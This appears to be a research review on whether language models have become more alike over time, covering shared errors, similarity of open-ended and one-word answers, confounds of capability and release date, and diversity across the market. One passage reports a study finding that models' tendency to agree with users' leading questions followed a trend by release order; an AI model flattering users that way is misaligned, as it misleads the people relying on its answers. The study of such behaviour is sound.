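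The researchers would then need to separate the effect of release date from other differences between the models, for example with a regression such as

similarity of a pair = a + b · (release year) + c · (accuracy) + d · (size) + e · (which developers).

The coefficient b is how much similarity changes over time among models of equal accuracy and size, and c is how much it changes with capability among models from the same year. If the researchers left out accuracy, b would include any increase in similarity that came from models becoming more accurate.

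The weakest and strongest models of this period are hard to compare on a single test. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists GPT-3 at 43.9 percent on MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects, but rates the leading models of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, which asks them to fix problems in real software. If a model guessed at random whenever it didn't know an answer, it would score 43.9 percent on MMLU by knowing only about a quarter of the answers, and its errors would match another model's only by chance. Today's leading models make so few errors on such exams that faulty answer keys could account for many of them. The measured overlap in errors could therefore rise even if the models had not learned more of the same misconceptions.

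### The gap before 2023

Few companies offered large language models between 2020 and 2022, so there are few pairs to compare from those years. Most models then were base models or had been only lightly trained to follow instructions, so comparing GPT-3 with a current assistant would partly measure the effect of post-training.

Companies also withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3 in January 2024. Even recent models can disappear quickly. Three of the 44 models that Parikh tested in July 2026 were no longer available through the same service in the autumn.

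Archived answers could fill part of the gap, but early developers often reported results on different tests. HELM, which used a common set of questions, published its first results in late 2022. These covered the original GPT-3, so a reanalysis of shared errors could include at least one model from 2020. It would provide little evidence about open-ended answers, because the best-known benchmarks mostly have questions with a right answer.

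In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) reanalysed archived answers from commercial services, collected from 2020 to 2022. The services detected sentiment in text, emotions in faces or commands in speech, and were not general-purpose language models. For each task, three companies' services had processed the same datasets every year, with 11 datasets across the three tasks.

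When one service improved, items that both of the others got wrong accounted for only about 10 percent of the improvement, although they had made up 27 percent of its errors. For example, Amazon's service made 303 fewer errors on a set of 12,000 reviews in 2021 than in 2020. It correctly classified 78 reviews that all three services had misclassified, but made new errors on another 78 that the other two also got wrong. If the other services did not change, the three made fewer errors overall but just as many shared ones, so their errors overlapped more relative to chance.

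Better models could therefore have more similar errors even if their developers did nothing to make them alike. Difficulty is a rival explanation, because services usually fix their easier mistakes first. Toups and colleagues found that difficulty could reproduce the pattern only if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, and they consider it a partial explanation.

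### Closer answers since 2023

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison by release date in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* They tested 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, on the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and on the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test in which participants name original uses for a common object, such as a shoe or a hammer. Each model answered each prompt once.

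The models came out in 27 different months, which the team sorted into nine consecutive groups of three. Within each group, they measured the embedding distance between answers that models from different developers gave to the same prompt. They then fitted a straight line to the results.

| | Alternate uses (10 objects) | Open-ended requests (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, earliest group | about 0.50 | about 0.34 |
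| Average distance, latest group | below 0.40 | just above 0.32 |
| Fitted change from one group to the next | −0.0139 | −0.0017 |
| Fitted change over the whole period | −0.11 (about 22%) | −0.013 (about 4%) |

The answers became more alike on both tasks, but the increase in similarity was much smaller on the requests that resemble ordinary use. Most of that smaller increase came from 2025 onwards.

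To keep developers with many models from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues drew one model per developer from each group and refitted the line, repeating this 1,000 times. The slope was negative every time on both tasks, so the result does not depend much on which model represents each developer. However, the pairs with the most influence on the line are concentrated in the earliest groups, which contain so few models that the draws could hardly vary there. The draws also do not separate release date from size or capability.

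The method may have exaggerated the change in the Alternate Uses Task. The team turned each model's whole list of uses into a single vector and did not control for length. If newer models write longer lists, those lists will include more of the obvious uses and could look more alike for that reason alone. The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, also cuts off its input after 256 tokens by default, so the comparison may have covered only the beginning of long answers.

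### More distinct wording in five model families

Qiu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models have become "more like themselves but not more like one another". They compared five open-weight families (Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, the Allen Institute's OLMo, Z.ai's GLM and IBM's Granite), using one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. They collected repeated answers to each prompt, which let them measure variation within models as well as between them.

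The distance between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those. The distance between different models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14. The table shows some of the changes in distance between models.

| Measure | Change from 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | +9.6% |
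| Longest shared word sequence (ROUGE-L) | +3.2% |
| Shared short phrases (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Number of paragraphs relative to length | −22.3% |
| Length in characters | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Opening phrases | +85.1% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

The count of 14 out of 21 does not mean that models became less alike overall, because some of the measures are closely related and some matter more than others. The models converged in their use of lists and paragraphs, which raters in the same study paid attention to when they judged how similar two answers were in form.

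The large changes in openings and closings may also be temporary, because a habit that spreads from model to model looks like divergence until most models have adopted it. If only two of five models end their answers by offering more help, for example, six of the ten pairs differ in this respect. No pair differs before the first model adopts the habit or after all five have.

The significance test resampled the prompts but kept the same models, so it gives good reason to expect similar results for other prompts of this kind, but not for models from other developers. With five models per year, one unusual release can affect four of the ten pairs. The releases were also not always comparable from year to year. The Granite models for 2024 and 2025 came out only four months apart, and the OLMo model for 2026 had a new hybrid architecture and had not gone through the final reinforcement learning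 stage.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that the embedding distance between models fell, so they agree where their measures overlap. Their samples differ a lot. Patel and colleagues included closed frontier models and started a year earlier, while most of Qiu and colleagues' models have 7 to 14 billion parameters. The samples cannot fully explain why the studies' other results differ, because Qiu and colleagues' own measures moved in opposite directions on the same answers.

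Their results suggest that models increasingly give the same general answer but differ more in its details and wording. Human ratings of meaning matched the sentence-by-sentence measure more closely than the whole-answer embedding, so the growing difference in details deserves at least as much weight as the growing similarity in general answers. However, some of that difference may be due to length. The models' answers differed more in length in 2026 than in 2024, and when one answer is much longer than the other, many of its sentences have no counterpart.

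The embedding distance between models can also fall just because each model has become more repetitive. Suppose every answer is a vector of length 1, and let m_A and m_B be the average vectors of two models' answers to one prompt. Then

average similarity of two answers by A = |m_A|²,

average similarity between A and B = |m_A| · |m_B| · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two averages. If cos θ stays at 0.8 while each model's similarity to itself rises from 0.64 to 0.81, the similarity between the models rises from 0.51 to 0.65. The distance falls from 0.49 to 0.35, more than Patel and colleagues observed on either task, although the two models' average answers still point in equally different directions.

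Patel and colleagues had only one answer per prompt from each model, so they could not check whether individual models had become more repetitive. Qiu and colleagues found that models did become more repetitive, which is plausibly part of why different models' answers grew more alike. Someone who asks two models the same question gets more similar answers whatever the cause, but greater repetitiveness could produce that similarity without developers copying one another or moving towards the same data.

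The same problem affects comparisons of which sentences models pick as important in a document. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found a median excess agreement of 0.056 between models from 2024 and 0.178 between models from 2026. But across repeated requests, the excess agreement of GPT-4o, from 2024, with itself was only 0.101, compared with 0.272 for the newer GPT-5.4. Two models as inconsistent as GPT-4o could hardly have reached 0.178 with each other, however similar their preferences were.

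### Six lineages in the one-word census

Parikh's census of one-word answers includes six lineages with at least five releases each, 58 models in all. Surprisal, which is lower when a model gives more common answers, generally fell from older to newer releases. The rank correlation between release order and surprisal within lineages was −0.27, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.042).

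A lineage usually includes different tiers of model, such as small, fast versions and large flagships, released in no regular order. The Gemini releases, for example, include both 2.5 Pro and 3.6 Flash. When Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12 and was no longer significant (p = 0.42).

| Lineage | Correlation with release order | Within one tier | Surprisal of selected releases, in bits |
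|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | −0.95 | −0.89 (Flash) | 2.5 Pro 2.11; 3.6 Flash 1.13 |
| Grok | −0.60 | −0.60 | 4.20 1.82; 4.5 1.17 |
| GPT | −0.47 | −0.47 | GPT-3.5 2.06; GPT-6.1 Sol 1.24 |
| Qwen | falls | −0.70 (flagships) | 2.5-72B 1.98; Qwen 3 releases 1.20 to 1.57 |
| Claude | −0.53 over the first nine releases | +0.40 (flagships) | 3 Haiku 2.29; Opus 4.5 1.00; Sonnet 5.5 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | no steady trend | no steady trend | V3-0324 1.61; V3.2 3.23; V4 Pro 1.81 |

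Four lineages therefore became more conventional. Claude's answers also became steadily more common up to Opus 4.5, which has the lowest score in the census, but several later releases gave less common answers, including Fable 5 (1.76) and Opus 5 (1.67). The reversal is uneven, since Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 all scored between 1.19 and 1.35. Without Claude, the correlation within tiers would be −0.40 and significant, but Parikh decided to exclude Claude after seeing the results, so this is weak evidence of a general trend.

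The decline was largest in categories where one answer already dominated. The average there fell from 1.04 bits for the oldest member of each lineage to 0.48 for the newest. In categories with no strong favourite, it fell from 2.90 to 2.51.

These scores compare each model with the whole census, in which recent models are the most numerous. If the usual answers have changed since 2023, an older model could look unusual now even if it agreed with other models of its time. Parikh partly addressed this by giving three release periods equal weight, which hardly changed the ranking. But the scores still compare each model with the pooled answers of all periods, so they do not show how close the models of 2023 were to one another. Newer models may also be more likely to reason before answering, which makes answers more conventional.

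The census could become the fixed test that earlier years lack. Parikh repeated 31 of the prompts with the 41 remaining models after about three months, and their combined answers differed only slightly more between the two rounds than between two random halves of the same data. Repeating the census should therefore reveal whether future releases change.

### A trend with capability or a trend with time

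Studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues found that errors overlap more among accurate models than among inaccurate ones, but they did not compare models by year. Their findings are easy to misread as evidence of change over time. Gorbett and colleagues, for instance, summarise them as finding that error correlation rises "as models become more capable".

If capability is the cause, small models released in 2026 should be no more alike than the 2023 flagships they match in accuracy. If the cause is something that changed over the period, such as the spread of chatbot-written text on the web or of common training methods, the 2026 models should be more alike than those flagships. Greater capability and common training methods could also both contribute.

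In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's results, change over time is hard to separate from change in the kind of model tested. Their 2024 group had four open-weight models and one closed model, none of them frontier models. Their 2026 group had one open-weight model and five closed models, and three of the six were frontier models. Across all years, agreement was 0.041 between small models and 0.164 between frontier models, so the change in the kind of model could account for nearly all of the rise in agreement from 0.056 in 2024 to 0.178 in 2026.

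Agreement also rose within narrower groups, from 0.046 to 0.094 among open-weight models between 2024 and 2025, and from 0.104 to 0.222 among frontier models between 2025 and 2026. But each of these figures comes from ten pairs at most. The researchers later tested four more OpenAI models and predicted that the newer ones would agree more with a leading model from the original group. Agreement ranged from 0.187 to 0.234 and did not rise with release date. The four models came out within a few months of each other, so this result does not rule out a slower trend.

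The newer models also agreed more with human readers, by 0.037 compared with 0.013. Some of the convergence may therefore come from models getting better at finding sentences that people consider important.

Studies of other behaviour have the same difficulty. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how easily 106 models agree with a user's leading question and found that this tendency followed a trend by release order. It could not separate the effect of release date from that of capability, because newer models are usually more capable and developers of closed models do not publish model sizes.

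Models' errors could become more correlated even as the models shared fewer of them. By Gorbett and colleagues' formula, two older models that each accept 40 percent of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.3, would both accept about 23 percent of those claims. Two newer models that each accept only 10 percent, with an error correlation of 0.6, would both accept about 6 percent, a drop of almost three quarters. The newer pair would be safer to rely on overall, but each model would be slightly less likely to catch the other's errors, rejecting 36 percent of the false claims the other accepts, compared with 42 percent for the older pair.

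### Pairs of models and the whole market

Even if any two models had become more alike, the answers that people receive could have become more varied, because there are more developers than in 2020. What matters then is also how many people use each model. Let s_i be the share of users who rely on model i. The chance that two random users have the same model is

H = Σ_i s_i².

If w is the average similarity of two answers by the same model, and b the average for two different models, then the average similarity between the two users' answers to the same question is

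H · w + (1 − H) · b.

The table gives some hypothetical values.

| Market | H | w | b | Similarity between two users' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model serves everyone | 1 | 0.80 | none | 0.80 |
| Five models with equal shares | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| One model with 80 percent, four with 5 percent each | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

In the second case, users receive slightly more varied answers than when there was only one model, although each model has become more repetitive. In the third, most people use the same model, so having four competitors adds little variety.

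None of the studies that compare models by release date weights them by how much people use them. Parikh expects that weighting the census by use would give more influence to the major developers' assistants, whose answers are more conventional than average.

New developers can also reduce shared failure, because adding a model to a group can lower the share of questions that every model misses but can never raise it. On competition mathematics, Chen found that predicting this share from the average correlation between pairs was accurate for groups of two models, but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. New developers may therefore have given the market less protection than pairwise correlations suggest, and nobody appears to have measured how that protection has changed since 2020.

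### Direction of change at each level

The table summarises the evidence on change over time, including findings on architecture and training data from earlier sections. "Unknown" means that no study described here indicates the direction of change.

| What is alike | Direction | Period | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad architecture | More alike, as most leading open-weight models became mixtures of experts | 2020–2026 | Good for open-weight models, none for closed ones |
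| Attention design | More varied within individual models, unclear between developers | 2022–2026 | Moderate, from a hand-picked set of releases |
| Training data | Unknown | 2020–2026 | None, because leading closed developers do not publish their full data |
| Internal representations | Unknown over time; similarity rises with capability on some measures | No comparison by release date | None for time, disputed for capability |
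| Mistakes | Unknown over time; more accurate models overlap more | No comparison by release date | None for time, moderate for capability |
| General meaning of open-ended answers | More alike | 2023–2026 | Moderate, with a small change on realistic requests |
| Details and wording of open-ended answers | Less alike on most measures | 2024–2026 | Weak, from five families of mostly small models |
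| One-word answers | More conventional in four of six lineages, no clear overall trend | GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and contemporaries | Weak to moderate |
| Choice of important sentences | More alike | 2024–2026 | Weak, because the newer models were also larger and more often closed |
| Answers across the whole market, weighted by use | Unknown | 2020–2026 | None |
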